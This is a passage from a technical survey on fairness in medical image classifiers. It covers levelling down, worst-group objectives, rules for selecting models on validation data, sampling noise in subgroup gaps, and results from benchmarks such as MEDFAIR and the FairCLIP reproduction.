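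Their own remedy was to add varied training images, made by using a generative network to blend a photograph with similar ones that share its label. With 10,000 training photographs, accuracy for the worse-served sex rose from 85.7% to 85.9% and overall accuracy from 89.4% to 89.6%, while the TPR gap widened from 23.2 to 24.7 points. Both sexes did slightly better, but the method would have failed if judged on the gap.

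When they also split each sex by label and kept adding images to whichever of the four groups did worst on held-out data, the gain was larger, but this time overall accuracy fell. With 160,000 training photographs, accuracy in the worst of the four groups rose from 61.7% to 68.1%, while overall accuracy dropped from 87.4% to 85.8%.

Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, found levelling down in medical images. They trained networks on MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert to recognise a collapsed lung, a fracture or the absence of any finding, and compared patients by sex, age, and race and ethnicity. One of their penalties works like the soft equalized-odds term, another compares whole score distributions, and a third uses an adversary. Raising λ did not improve any performance measure for any subgroup, except by exchanging sensitivity for specificity.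 All three penalties reached equalized odds at large λ, but with much lower AUC and worse calibration. Methods that target the worst-served subgroup, such as GroupDRO and JTT, did no better than showing the network equal numbers of images from each subgroup.

Later results are more mixed. *Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) covers 44 prediction tasks on tabular data, some of them medical. In these tasks, one group gained while another lost, which the study contrasts with the levelling down found in image classifiers. This difference fits Zietlow and colleagues' explanation, because models for tabular data seldom fit their training data perfectly.

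In *Achieving Fairness Without Harm via Selective Demographic Experts* (AAAI 2026), Tan, Wang and colleagues tested seven earlier methods on skin lesions, chest X-rays and retinal maps for glaucoma, with two sensitive attributes for each. Compared with ordinary training, the AUC gap narrowed in 23 of the 42 comparisons, but in 9 of those 23 the lowest subgroup AUC also fell. On skin lesions, for example, one method cut the gap between men and women from 2.76 points to 0.75, but the lower of the two AUCs dropped from 82.8% to 81.8%. Many of the differences are under a point and come from three training runs, so chance probably decided some of the 42 comparisons. Even so, the worse-served patients did not always gain when the gap narrowed.

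*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) compares general image models in a similar way. On one task, twelve of the fourteen approaches had worst-group scores within 1.4 points of one another. The other two scored 79.3 and 77.1, compared with 83.9 for the best approach.

*FairGen* (2026) uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to add synthetic images of skin disease, brain scans and chest X-rays to the training data. In one comparison, the AUC for men, the worse-served group, rose from 0.71 to 0.74, which accounted for most of the narrowing of the gap between men and women.

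### The argument against levelling down in diagnosis

Mittelstadt and colleagues imagine a program that predicts lung cancer and misses more cases among Black patients than among white ones. The developer can reclassify some uncertain Black patients as high-risk, which finds more cancers but also causes more false alarms. A gap may still remain when the extra false alarms become unacceptable. The developer could then close it by reclassifying some white patients as low-risk, but this would miss more cancers among white patients without finding any more among Black patients.

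Their case against taking it can be set out in four steps:

1. Finding a cancer is valuable to the patient who has it, so a lower TPR harms white patients.
2. Lowering the TPR for white patients does not raise it for Black patients.
3. A correct diagnosis is not a scarce good. Withholding it from one patient does not free it for another.
4. A change that harms some people and benefits nobody is not an improvement.

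Philosophers call the idea behind the last step the person-affecting view. Strict egalitarians reject it because they hold that equality is good in itself, even when it benefits no one. On their view, abolishing public housing would be an improvement in one respect if it removed an inequality between tenants. Most egalitarians, though, also care how well off people are.

The claim that lowering one group's TPR does not help the other is the most open to doubt in practice. It holds exactly when each subgroup has its own decision threshold, because moving A's threshold doesn't change B's diagnoses. During training, the subgroups share one set of parameters, and a step that improves the network on B's images may unavoidably reduce its accuracy on A's. Showing that a loss was needless requires a second model that performs equally well on B and better on A. Zietlow and colleagues had stronger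 evidence, because the untreated network performed better on both groups.

Levelling down happens even when nobody intends it, because it often achieves parity with the least loss of accuracy. Changing the diagnoses the model is least sure about reduces accuracy the least, and both subgroups have some of these. In the earlier example of two groups with bell-shaped scores, the most accurate way to equalise the TPRs lowered A's from 84% to 81% and raised B's from 77% to 81%.

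### What can be said for strict parity

The argument against levelling down fails where patients compete for places, as in triage, because helping one subgroup takes places from another. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept levelling down when it removes an entrenched advantage in access to something scarce. They add that a classifier usually has no information about how much of the resource exists, so equal true positive rates may not produce a fair allocation.

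People who learn that a tool misses disease more often in their group may also reasonably distrust and avoid it, even if it is more accurate than the doctor they would otherwise see. Social egalitarians argue that a lasting gap in quality can weaken people's standing as equal citizens. Mittelstadt and colleagues reply that levelling down does not restore that standing. In 1971 the US Supreme Court upheld the decision of Jackson, Mississippi, to close its public swimming pools instead of desegregating them. The closure treated everyone alike, but it still showed that the city preferred having no public pools to having integrated ones.

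The same case illustrates that legal equality need not help the worse-served group. US courts have repeatedly accepted levelling down as a remedy for unequal treatment, though its status under EU non-discrimination law is more complicated. A developer may therefore have a legal reason to seek parity but no legal duty to reach it by helping that group.

Levelling down can also be used to press for improvement. When Benton County in Oregon faced a lawsuit over same-sex marriage, it suspended all marriage licences until the courts had settled the law, and supporters of same-sex marriage saw this as a step forward. Mittelstadt and colleagues suggest that a developer could hold down performance for the larger group until the model works for everybody, which would give buyers a commercial reason to pay for better data. In medicine this would mean knowingly giving patients worse diagnoses, so refusing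 to release the model seems a better way to apply the same pressure.

If the labels are biased, the measured gap may be wrong. In Zhang and colleagues' study, software extracted the label "No finding" from radiologists' written reports. A radiologist reread 1,200 of these reports and agreed with the label in only 64.1% of them. Agreement was lowest for patients over 80 and highest for those aged 18 to 40, and the networks performed worst on the oldest patients, so part of the age gap may come from the labels. A drop in measured accuracy for the better-served subgroup may not be a real loss either, as in the earlier example where an equal-TPR requirement raised true accuracy.

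Wrong labels are not a good reason to aim for equal performance on those labels. A gap may instead arise because X-rays are harder to read in older patients, who often have several diseases at once. Zhang and colleagues advise finding the cause of a gap before trying to close it, and conclude that "Not all gaps need to be corrected."

### Protecting the worst-served subgroup

Worst-group training, also called minimax fairness, replaces the gap with the error of the subgroup that does worst:

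$$\min_h\;\max_g\;\epsilon_g(h),$$

where $\epsilon_g(h)$ is the error of model $h$ in subgroup $g$. If the error is the number of missed cases per 100 diseased patients, the opening table gives 20 for the original model, 13 if B improves, 20 if only A gets worse and 27 if both do. The objective rewards the first change and penalises the last. It is indifferent to harming A alone, since B remains the worst-served group either way. Zhang and colleagues would close this loophole by accepting only models in which no subgroup could do better without another doing worse.

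This objective gives absolute priority to the worst-served group, which is an ethical choice as much as a technical one. It resembles the philosopher John Rawls's principle that inequalities are acceptable if they benefit the worst off. If group A's detections fell from 90 to 82 and group B's rose from 80 to 81, the change would be an improvement under this objective, although seven more patients would go undiagnosed. Prioritarians, who give extra weight to gains for the worse off but still count everyone's, could reject that trade-off.

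A model that calls every image diseased is useless, but it has a TPR of 100% in every subgroup and so maximizes a worst-group objective based on the TPR alone. Zietlow and colleagues therefore used worst-group accuracy.

Mittelstadt and colleagues instead propose minimum rate constraints, under which the developer picks the most accurate model that gives every subgroup at least a set TPR, precision or other rate. They implement this by shifting each subgroup's scores by its own offset. Lowering the rate of a subgroup already above the minimum does not help meet the constraint.

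In the bell-curve example, a TPR floor of 84% would leave A as it was and raise B's TPR from 77% to 84%. Overall accuracy would fall from 80.7% to 80.4%, only a slightly larger drop than under the equal-TPR solution that made A worse. B's healthy patients would be worse off, with 31 false alarms per 100 instead of 23.

Mittelstadt and colleagues tested floors on the share of positive decisions each group receives, using census records. As the floor rose, women's share increased until it matched men's, and then both increased together. They measured these results on the training records, and they note that a floor usually lowers accuracy more than an ordinary parity constraint with the same gap. The developer must also justify the level of the floor, since it cannot be calculated.

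### Designs meant to harm nobody

Positive-sum fairness accepts a wider gap as long as no subgroup does worse than before. The MultiFair results for glaucoma would qualify with the older VGG network as the baseline, because both sexes gained even though the gap between them widened. @demographic (2024), in *New Study Shows How Positive-Sum Fairness Impacts Medical AI Models*, describes a test of the idea on MIMIC-CXR. The test compared the AUC of four networks in each racial group for detecting lung lesions, pneumonia, fluid around the lungs and consolidation, all of which earlier work had linked to ethnicity.

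A no-harm constraint turns the same idea into a condition on training or selection. Each subgroup's expected loss must be no higher than under the pooled model, which is trained in the ordinary way on all patients. Tan and colleagues built their method, FairSDE, around this condition. Unlike adversarial training, which hides the subgroup, FairSDE trains the network's features to reveal it. For each combination of subgroup and diagnosis, it learns a central point, pulls matching images towards it and pushes others away. Each subgroup has its own small classifier that uses these features, and Tan and colleagues call the combination a demographic expert.

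An expert for a small subgroup may be worse than the pooled model, so FairSDE compares the two on validation data. The greedy version gives each subgroup whichever model performs better on it. The other version chooses the combination that makes the gap small and overall accuracy high, subject to the no-harm condition. The table shows AUCs in percent, averaged over three runs.

| Dataset and attribute | Worst group, pooled | Worst group, FairSDE | Gap, pooled | Gap, FairSDE |
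|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions, sex | 82.78 | 83.48 | 2.76 | 2.65 |
| Skin lesions, age | 75.13 | 76.03 | 13.05 | 12.17 |
| Chest X-rays, sex | 81.53 | 81.92 | 1.54 | 1.33 |
| Chest X-rays, race | 81.70 | 82.17 | 0.44 | 0.26 |
| Glaucoma, sex | 80.54 | 81.20 | 2.36 | 1.81 |
| Glaucoma, race | 78.13 | 78.61 | 6.58 | 6.12 |

Every entry improved, and overall AUC rose in all six comparisons. The gains are small, at most 0.9 points for the worst-served group, and the age gap on skin lesions is still 12 points. A simpler design, with separate classifiers on the pooled model's features, did much better on the glaucoma images, where it raised the lower of the two sexes' AUCs to 84.21%. That dataset has equal numbers from each racial group and nearly equal numbers of men and women. On the skin lesions, where the groups are unequal in size, the simpler design made the worst-served group worse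 off.

The condition holds on the validation images but may fail on new ones. In one glaucoma run, the greedy rule chose the experts for both sexes, and the AUC for one sex fell from 83.80% to 83.66% on the test images. Tan and colleagues warn that the selection may fail if new patients differ much from the validation set.

"No harm" also means no harm compared with the pooled model, so a group can still be given a worse model than the best one available. In another run, the experts reached test AUCs of 82.17% and 83.13% for the two sexes. The version that minimises the gap gave the second group the pooled model instead, with an AUC of 82.02%. This cut the gap from 0.95 points to 0.15 by withholding a better model that the developers already had. By the argument of Mittelstadt and colleagues, this is levelling down, even though neither group did worse than with the pooled model.

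SPARE, a 2026 method for skin images, trains a separate network to serve each subgroup as well as possible instead of aiming for parity. The difficulty is choosing which images to train each network on. In its experiments, a network for darker skin trained only on darker skin did worse than one trained on lighter skin, because there were so few images of darker skin. Adding images from other subgroups helped at first but reduced performance once they made up too large a share of the training data.

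SPARE therefore gives every training image a weight between 0 and 1 for each target subgroup. The weight is higher if the image is close to the boundary between diagnoses, where it is most useful for training, and if it resembles the target subgroup's images. SPARE uses one classifier that predicts the diagnosis and another that predicts the subgroup, and measures the smallest change to the image that would flip each prediction. It combines these two distances in a weighted sum, and a smaller sum gives the image a larger weight.

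The experiments used one collection of more than 16,000 images of over 100 skin conditions, grouped by light and dark skin, and another of more than 25,000 images in eight diagnostic categories, grouped by age. SPARE improved the F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity, for both subgroups in each collection, with two network types. Resemblance to the target subgroup mattered more than closeness to the diagnostic boundary, and using both worked best. Fully separate networks performed best, and sharing the early layers reduced computation with some loss of performance.

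FairSDE and SPARE both need to know the patient's subgroup to choose the model. *Fair Distillation* uses the subgroup only in training. It first trains one network with fair identity scaling, then freezes it and fits a separate final layer, the teacher, for each subgroup. It then trains a single new final layer, the student, with a weight of 0.95 on reproducing the scores from each patient's own teacher and 0.05 on the diagnosis labels. The paper reports higher accuracy, both overall and within subgroups, and smaller gaps than earlier methods. However, when two teachers score the same features differently, the student cannot match both, so it can treat subgroups differently only to the extent that the image reveals the patient's subgroup.

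| Design | What the hospital has to run | Attribute needed at diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-group training | One network | No |
| Extra synthetic images | One network | No |
| Distillation into one student | One network | No |
| Floor for each subgroup | One network and an offset per subgroup | Yes |
| FairSDE | Two networks and a small classifier per subgroup | Yes |
| SPARE | One network per subgroup, or partly shared ones | Yes |

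Tan and colleagues justify using the attribute by pointing out that doctors routinely consider age, sex and ethnicity. Hospitals nearly always record age and sex, but a patient whose race is recorded wrongly would get the wrong model, and one whose race is unknown would have to use the pooled model.

### A pneumonia classifier that helped both sexes unequally

*Explainable AI for chest radiographs* (Haupt, Jolkver and Schwerk, 2026) shows how hard it can be to say who gains when a gap is closed. They trained a network to detect pneumonia on a public collection of 26,684 chest X-rays and tested it on 1,000 of them, with 250 diseased and 250 healthy images for each sex. To reduce the differences between the sexes, they balanced each training batch by sex and disease and added adversarial training with a weight that rose to 0.45. Each version of the model averaged the scores of five networks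 and used one decision threshold for both sexes, chosen by Youden's J.

| | Men, before | Men, after | Women, before | Women, after | Gap, before | Gap, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.882 | 0.878 | 0.837 | 0.851 | 0.045 | 0.026 |
| Specificity | 0.780 | 0.748 | 0.707 | 0.723 | 0.073 | 0.025 |
| Sensitivity | 0.820 | 0.860 | 0.800 | 0.804 | 0.020 | 0.056 |

The gaps between men and women in AUC and specificity narrowed, but the sensitivity gap nearly tripled. Women still improved slightly on all three measures. The network detected pneumonia in 201 of the 250 women who had it, up from 200, and false alarms among the 250 healthy women fell from 73 to 69. The sensitivity gap widened because the network found ten more cases in men.

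About two thirds of the narrowing in the specificity gap came from a rise in false alarms among men, from 55 to 63. Taken alone, this rise looks like levelling down, but the change for men may be due more to the threshold than to the fairness method. The threshold had fallen from 0.462 to 0.425, and a lower threshold both finds more cases and raises more false alarms, as happened for men.

The evidence for any of these shifts is weak. The 95% interval for the sensitivity gap ran from −0.049 to 0.090 before the treatment and from −0.006 to 0.122 after it, so chance could account for the increase. Adversarial training alone brought the AUC gap to 0.003, closer to parity than the combined method did, but the combined method had the highest overall AUC.

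Whether men gained depends on how the classifier is used. In the balanced test set, men got ten more correct detections and eight more false alarms. Haupt and colleagues point out that pneumonia is much rarer in practice. If 10% of 1,000 men had it, the same rates would mean four more cases found and about 29 more false alarms. Men would benefit overall if missing a case does more than about seven times the harm of a false alarm. That is plausible in screening, but less so where each alarm leads to antibiotics or a hospital stay.

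## Choosing the settings on validation data

One version of Haupt and colleagues' pneumonia classifier had the smallest AUC gap, and another had the highest overall AUC. They had to decide which version counted as better, and any developer who trains one network under several settings has to make the same kind of decision.

Developers usually start by splitting the patients into three sets. They train the network on the first, compare settings on the second (the validation set), and use the third (the test set) once, at the end. All images of one patient belong in the same set, because a network can memorise a patient's anatomy.

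Next, the developer lists candidate values for each setting, including the penalty weight λ, the learning rate (the size of each training step) and perhaps a trigger threshold like the one Zubair and colleagues use. Four weights and three learning rates make 12 combinations, and each needs its own training run unless a single network covers all the weights, as in the glaucoma sweep. When there are many settings, a search program can use the results so far to pick each new combination. Finally, the developer applies a selection rule to the validation results to choose one model, and only that model is evaluated on the test set.

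Published work is often vague about the rule used to choose settings. Zong and colleagues checked 17 papers on fairness methods and benchmarks for this rule. Five papers gave none. Three reported the whole trade-off between fairness and accuracy instead of using a rule. One reported the best test result for each measure separately, so its best AUC and its smallest gap may belong to different models.

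### Five rules and five winners

Suppose five training runs gave the validation results below for subgroups A and B, which are equal in size. For simplicity, the overall AUC here is the mean of the two subgroup AUCs. With real data, it also depends on how A's patients rank against B's by score.

| Model | AUC, A | AUC, B | Overall AUC | AUC gap | Equity-scaled AUC | Distance to ideal point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
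| 1 | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.855 | 0.17 | 0.731 | 0.050 |
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.850 | 0.12 | 0.759 | 0.042 |
| 3 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.850 | 0.06 | 0.802 | 0.060 |
| 4 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.820 | 0.02 | 0.804 | 0.110 |
| 5 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.805 | 0.01 | 0.797 | 0.132 |

Each of five common rules leads to a different model:

- **Best overall AUC** gives model 1, which serves B worst of all.
- **Smallest distance to an ideal point** gives model 2. The ideal point combines the best AUC that any model reached in each subgroup, here 0.94 for A and 0.82 for B. Model 2 falls short by 0.03 in both, and $\sqrt{0.03^2+0.03^2}$ is 0.042.
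- **Best worst-group AUC on the trade-off curve** gives model 3. The curve in this rule runs between the subgroups' AUCs. A model lies on it if no other model does better in one subgroup without doing worse in the other.
- **Best equity-scaled AUC** gives model 4.
- **Smallest AUC gap subject to a floor** gives model 5, if the floor is an overall AUC of 0.80.

Models 4 and 5 are worse than model 3 for both subgroups, so the two of the five rules that choose them level down. The usual plot of accuracy against the gap doesn't show this. Models 4 and 5 both lie on its curve, because no other model matches either of them on both overall AUC and gap. When one subgroup's AUC is plotted against the other's, only models 1, 2 and 3 lie on the curve. If the developer first discards every model off this second curve, the equity-scaled AUC and the smallest gap both lead to model 3.

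Under the worst-group rule, restricting the choice to models on the curve only breaks ties. A dominated model can at best tie for the highest worst-group AUC, because the model that dominates it has at least as high an AUC in both subgroups.

The last rule depends heavily on the floor. Raising it from 0.80 to 0.81 changes the selected model from model 5 to model 4, and at 0.83 the rule selects model 3. The ideal point depends on which models are compared. Without model 1, it would move to 0.91 and 0.82, and models 2 and 3 would tie. None of the five rules uses error rates. A developer who cares about the TPR gap needs to include it in the rule, together with the decision threshold.

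### MEDFAIR

Zong and colleagues tested how much the rule matters on real images. Their benchmark, MEDFAIR, covers ten public datasets of chest X-rays, skin and eye photographs, eye scans, CT scans and brain MRI. The smallest has fewer than 200 scans and the largest has 370,955 X-rays. Pairing the datasets with age, sex, race or skin type as the sensitive attribute gave 18 combinations.

They compared ordinary training with ten other methods:

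- One shows the network equal numbers of images from each subgroup, and one gives each subgroup its own final classifier.
- Three use an adversary or a similar device to remove information about the sensitive attribute from the network's features.
- Two try to separate features that carry the disease from features that carry the attribute.
- The last three are GroupDRO, SWAD and SAM. SWAD and SAM do not use the attribute at all. SWAD averages the network's parameters over many training steps, and SAM looks for parameters that can change slightly without raising the loss much.

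Each method got 20 search runs per combination, and the reported results are averages over three random seeds. In all, the project trained more than 7,000 networks and took about 6,800 hours on graphics processors.

Zong and colleagues compared three selection rules using ordinary training, where they searched only over the learning rate. They ranked the rules from 1 (best) to 3 on each combination and averaged the ranks.

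| Selection rule | Rank for overall AUC | Rank for worst-group AUC | Rank for AUC gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best overall AUC | 1.56 | 2.53 | 2.29 |
| Smallest distance to ideal point | 2.19 | 1.93 | 2.05 |
| Best worst-group AUC on the curve | 2.29 | 1.49 | 1.65 |

The worst-group rule performed significantly better than the overall rule for the worst-served subgroup, and its loss in overall AUC was not significant. A developer can therefore help that subgroup a little without adding a fairness term or doing extra training runs.

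The gain was small, though. Averaged over the 18 combinations, the worst-group rule raised worst-group AUC by about one point and lowered overall AUC by just over half a point. On the two large chest X-ray collections, it raised worst-group AUC in all six comparisons, by at most 0.6 points. On datasets with a few hundred scans, the change ranged from a gain of 8.0 points to a loss of 6.8. These differences are more likely due to chance than to the rule.

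Zong and colleagues then used the worst-group rule to compare the eleven methods. The table shows average ranks for some of them, from 1 (best) to 11 (worst).

| Method | Rank for overall AUC | Rank for worst-group AUC | Rank for AUC gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 4.63 | 5.12 | 5.64 |
| Equal numbers per subgroup | 5.52 | 6.13 | 7.49 |
| Adversarial training (LAFTR) | 5.25 | 4.55 | 5.58 |
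| GroupDRO | 6.32 | 5.69 | 5.20 |
| SWAD | 2.80 | 2.79 | 6.41 |

No method was significantly better than ordinary training on any of the three measures. The methods that use the sensitive attribute ranked about the same as ordinary training or lower, so there was little advantage for a test to detect.

The evidence on SWAD is less clear. Its average rank on worst-group AUC was 2.3 better than that of ordinary training, but with eleven methods and 18 combinations, the statistical test that Zong and colleagues used requires a difference of about 3.6. The test could easily have missed a real benefit. For example, when skin lesion images were grouped by age, SWAD raised the worst-group AUC from 77.5% to 86.7% and cut the AUC gap from 14.7 points to 5.7. Across all combinations, its gaps were about average because it tended to help every subgroup, including the best-served one.

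Giving every method the same search budget of 20 runs favored methods with fewer settings. That is enough to tune a learning rate thoroughly, but one of the methods that separate features has five settings, and 20 runs cover their combinations only sparsely. Some fairness methods might have done better with a longer search, though few hospitals would pay for one.

Zong and colleagues also tested the selected models on other datasets without retraining them. Networks trained on CheXpert chest X-rays classified MIMIC-CXR images, and vice versa. The researchers did the same with two sets of brain scans from different types of MRI scanner. Again, no method was significantly better than ordinary training, and some that had ranked above it on their original dataset ranked below it on the new one. SWAD still ranked first for overall and worst-group AUC.

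Most later comparisons have had similar results. *FairTune* tested two newer fairness methods against a pretrained network that had continued ordinary training on the medical images. FairPrune removes parameters from a trained network, and FSCL discourages features that reveal the sensitive attribute. Over 14 combinations of dataset and attribute, worst-group AUC averaged 69.1% for FairPrune, 70.3% for FSCL and 76.7% for the simpler network. The 2026 benchmark of fourteen approaches described earlier also found little difference between most of them on one task. Newer methods, such as the worst-group margin of Kurian and colleagues, have shown clear gains over ordinary training, but mainly in their developers' own experiments.

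### Sampling noise in a gap

Differences of one point are hard to interpret because validation sets contain few diseased patients from each subgroup. A TPR measured on $n$ diseased patients has a standard error of $\sqrt{\text{TPR}(1-\text{TPR})/n}$. For the difference between two subgroups with $n$ diseased patients each and the same true TPR, it is

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{2\,\text{TPR}\,(1-\text{TPR})}{n}}.$$

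With a TPR of 0.8 and 100 diseased patients in each of two subgroups, the standard error of the TPR gap is $\sqrt{0.32/100}$, or about 0.057. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times as large, or about 0.11. Reducing it to 0.02 requires $0.32\times(1.96/0.02)^2$, or about 3,070, diseased patients per subgroup.

| Diseased patients per subgroup | Standard error of the TPR gap | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
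| 41 | 0.088 | ±0.17 |
| 100 | 0.057 | ±0.11 |
| 400 | 0.028 | ±0.06 |
| 1,000 | 0.018 | ±0.04 |
| 3,070 | 0.010 | ±0.02 |

The first row shows the number of Asian patients with glaucoma in FairVision's validation set of 1,000. The set has many more White patients with glaucoma, about 373, but the standard error of the TPR gap between the two subgroups is still 0.066, which gives a margin of ±0.13. Even with an unlimited number of White patients, the margin would be ±0.12, so the set has too few Asian patients with glaucoma to check a tolerance of 0.05.

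More subgroups make the problem worse, because the gap is then the difference between the largest and smallest values. Five age bands, each with a true TPR of 0.8 and 100 diseased patients, would have an average measured gap of about 0.09.

Rules that use the AUC are somewhat less noisy, because the AUC also uses data from healthy patients. Even so, if the true AUC is 0.85, the AUC measured on the roughly 85 Asian validation patients in FairVision has a standard error of about 0.043, which is larger than the AUC gain of about 0.01 from the worst-group rule in MEDFAIR.

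Comparing two models is easier than measuring either one's performance, because both models classify the same patients. If the sample includes many hard cases, both models perform worse, and the difference between them changes less. Only the patients on whom the models disagree affect that difference. If two models disagree about 10 of 100 diseased patients in each subgroup, the standard error of the difference between their TPR gaps is about 0.045, compared with 0.080 if each model had its own sample of patients.

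### Why the best of many runs looks too good

Because of this noise, choosing the setting with the smallest measured gap tends to underestimate that setting's true gap. Suppose a developer tries 20 penalty weights that have no effect, so every model has a true TPR gap of 0.10. The validation set has 100 diseased patients per subgroup, and any two models classify about ten patients in each subgroup differently. The measured gaps scatter around the true value, and the smallest of the 20 is about 0.05 on average. The developer would conclude that tuning had halved the gap, but on new patients it would still be 0.10. With 100 settings, the smallest measured gap would be about 0.03.

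The developer uses the test set only after choosing a model, so the luck that made that model look best on the validation patients doesn't carry over to the test result. If the developer also uses the test set to choose the model, no unused data are left to correct the estimate of its performance.

The bias also distorts comparisons when one method has more settings than another, as in the work of Özbulak and colleagues. Giving each method the same search budget, as MEDFAIR does, removes most of the imbalance. Some remains if one method's results vary more from run to run, because the best of several results is further above their average when the results are more spread out.

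### FairCLIP and its reproduction

The gain published for FairCLIP disappeared when other researchers repeated the experiment and chose the model on validation data. For *FairCLIP*, Luo, Shi and colleagues (2024) collected retinal images and clinical notes from 10,000 patients and split the patients into 7,000 for training, 1,000 for validation and 2,000 for testing. They trained CLIP on the image-note pairs without diagnosis labels.

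FairCLIP's penalty comes from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest cost. Its inputs are the match scores $p$ of all patients in the batch and the match scores $q$ of one subgroup. The Sinkhorn distance between them is

$$W=\min_{\gamma}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{(p,q)\sim\gamma}\big[c(p,q)\big]+\kappa\,H(\gamma)\Big).$$

Here γ is a plan that pairs scores from one set with scores from the other, and $c(p,q)$ measures how far a score moves from $p$ to $q$. If $c$ is the absolute difference, turning the scores 0.2 and 0.4 into 0.3 and 0.5 gives an average of 0.1. The last term, weighted by κ, favours plans that spread each score over many scores in the other set, which makes the distance quick to compute. FairCLIP adds up the distances of all subgroups, multiplies the sum by λ and adds the result to CLIP's ordinary loss.

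On the smaller of two networks, Luo and colleagues reported both higher AUC and smaller equalized-odds gaps in most comparisons. On the larger network, overall AUC also rose, but the equalized-odds gap widened for all four attributes they tested (race, sex, ethnicity and language). For race, it grew from 10.8 to 18.3 points.

Bakker and colleagues found that the published code used the test set to choose its best model. They reran the experiment using the validation set instead, again with three runs per setting. The table compares the two studies' results for sex on the smaller network, in percentages or percentage points.

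| | Luo, no fairness term | Luo, FairCLIP | Bakker, no fairness term | Bakker, FairCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall AUC | 67.8 | 69.8 | 70.1 | 65.7 |
| Equalized-odds gap | 10.0 | 3.0 | 6.2 | 9.4 |
| Standard deviation of that gap between runs | 0.6 | 2.1 | 6.5 | 1.8 |

FairCLIP improved both measures in the first study but worsened both in the second. Bakker and colleagues think that choosing the settings on the test set may explain why the original ones looked so good. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the AUC of the network without the fairness term also differed by 2.3 points between the studies.

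Neither study had enough runs to determine the effect on the gap. With the spread that Bakker and colleagues saw, it would take about 17 runs of each version to distinguish a difference of 3.2 points from the variation in training. Another of their results suggests that chance plays a large part. The model they trained to be fair across languages had a race gap of 7.0 points in equalized odds, half that of the model trained to be fair across races.

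A value of the penalty weight λ means little without the scale of the distances it multiplies. The supplement to *FairCLIP* (2024) gives a weight of 0.0000001, which still has an effect because the distances for small subgroups run into the thousands in the published code. In Bakker and colleagues' corrected version, the distances are mostly below 1, and their search settled on a weight of 0.07, which is 700,000 times as large.

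This search took 864 of the project's 990 computing hours. It selected the settings with the highest overall AUC on the validation set, a rule that ignores the fairness gap and so tends to favour a weak penalty. No weight tried in the search improved fairness without a marked drop in performance.

In another experiment in the supplement, the networks trained further on diagnosis labels, and FairCLIP's advantage was smaller. For sex, the smaller network's overall AUC was 81.9% with the fairness term and 81.2% without it, and its equalized-odds gap was 5.6 points with the term and 6.8 without it. The reproduction did not cover this experiment.

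### Making the choice more reliable

The simplest safeguard is to train each setting several times with different random seeds. Two runs with the same settings give different models because training starts from random values and uses the images in random order. Averaging the results for each setting before applying the selection rule makes it less likely that a setting is chosen because of one lucky run. As with MultiFair's six runs, averaging does not reduce the noise that comes from having few patients.

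Nested validation avoids the optimistic bias that comes from measuring a model's performance on the same data used to choose it. The developer divides the patients into, for example, five parts and sets one aside. The developer then runs the whole procedure (the grid, the training runs and the selection rule) on the other four parts and uses the chosen model to make predictions for the part set aside. After each part has been set aside once, every patient has a prediction from a model trained and chosen without their data. With 20 settings, this takes at least 100 training runs instead of 20. The five rounds may choose different settings, so the result measures how well the procedure works, not how good any one model is. To produce the final model, the developer runs the procedure once more on all the data.

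A further advantage is that every patient counts towards the test result. A test set of 2,000 from the FairCLIP collection has about 164 Asian patients, while the whole collection has 819. If half of the Asian patients have glaucoma and the TPR is 0.8, testing on the whole collection lowers the standard error of their TPR from 0.044 to 0.020.

Confidence intervals on the gap make it harder to mistake noise for an improvement. Suppose the measured TPRs are 0.82 and 0.78, with 100 diseased patients in each subgroup. The measured gap of 0.04 is within a tolerance of 0.05, but its 95% interval runs from −0.07 to 0.15, well beyond that tolerance. When no simple formula applies, the developer can use the bootstrap, which means drawing patients at random with replacement, recomputing the gap, repeating this thousands of times and taking the middle 95% of the results. Each draw should be a whole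 patient, not a single image.

The gap between the largest and smallest subgroup values is never negative, so its confidence interval can exclude zero even when all subgroups are equal. Signed differences between pairs of subgroups are safer. A confidence interval computed on the validation set doesn't account for the settings having been chosen on the same data, so the reported interval should come from test patients.

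A developer can account for noise in the validation results when choosing a setting. In one common approach, the developer subtracts the standard error of the best validation score from that score, then considers every setting that scores above the resulting threshold. The developer picks the one with the smallest penalty weight, because the data give no good reason to prefer a stronger penalty.

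Finally, publishing the results of every setting lets readers apply their own rule. In the table of five models, a hospital that saw only model 5 would not know that model 3 performed better for both subgroups. The full results also help readers judge whether the penalty works. It probably does if the gap falls steadily as λ rises. If the gap jumps up and down, and the settings on either side of the chosen one gave poor results, the chosen model probably did well by chance.

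### FairTune

FairTune's search optimizes fairness on the validation set and leaves the training loss unchanged. The vanishing training gap is therefore not a problem, because the network has not trained on the validation images.

FairTune starts from a vision transformer, an image network with 12 blocks, already trained on everyday photographs. Each block contains attention layers, fully connected layers and normalisation layers. Treating each type of layer in each block as one component gives 36 components, and FairTune decides for each whether medical training updates it or leaves it frozen. Freezing more components limits what the network can learn from the medical images, but also makes it less able to memorise them.

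The choice is a list ω of 36 zeros and ones, called a mask, and the search has two levels:

$$\omega^*=\arg\max_{\omega}\;\min_g\;\text{AUC}_g^{\text{val}}\big(\phi^*(\omega)\big),\qquad \phi^*(\omega)=\arg\min_{\phi}\;L_{\text{task}}^{\text{train}}(\theta_0+\omega\odot\phi).$$

The inner level uses ordinary cross-entropy training to find the best changes φ to the pretrained parameters $\theta_0$, and the symbol ⊙ means that only the unfrozen components change. The outer level searches for the mask whose trained network has the highest worst-group AUC on the validation images. Because there are $2^{36}$ possible masks, about 69 billion, a search program tries masks similar to those that have done well so far, together with a learning rate, and stops unpromising runs early. The outer level needs no gradient, so it can use the real AUC, whereas a penalty would need a surrogate.

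The FairTune paper tests its method on seven datasets, with 14 combinations of dataset and attribute, and tunes the learning rate of every competing method by the same worst-group rule. The table shows averages in percent or percentage points.

| Method | Overall AUC | Worst-group AUC | AUC gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All layers trainable | 79.9 | 76.7 | 4.6 |
| Only attention layers trainable | 81.5 | 77.9 | 5.7 |
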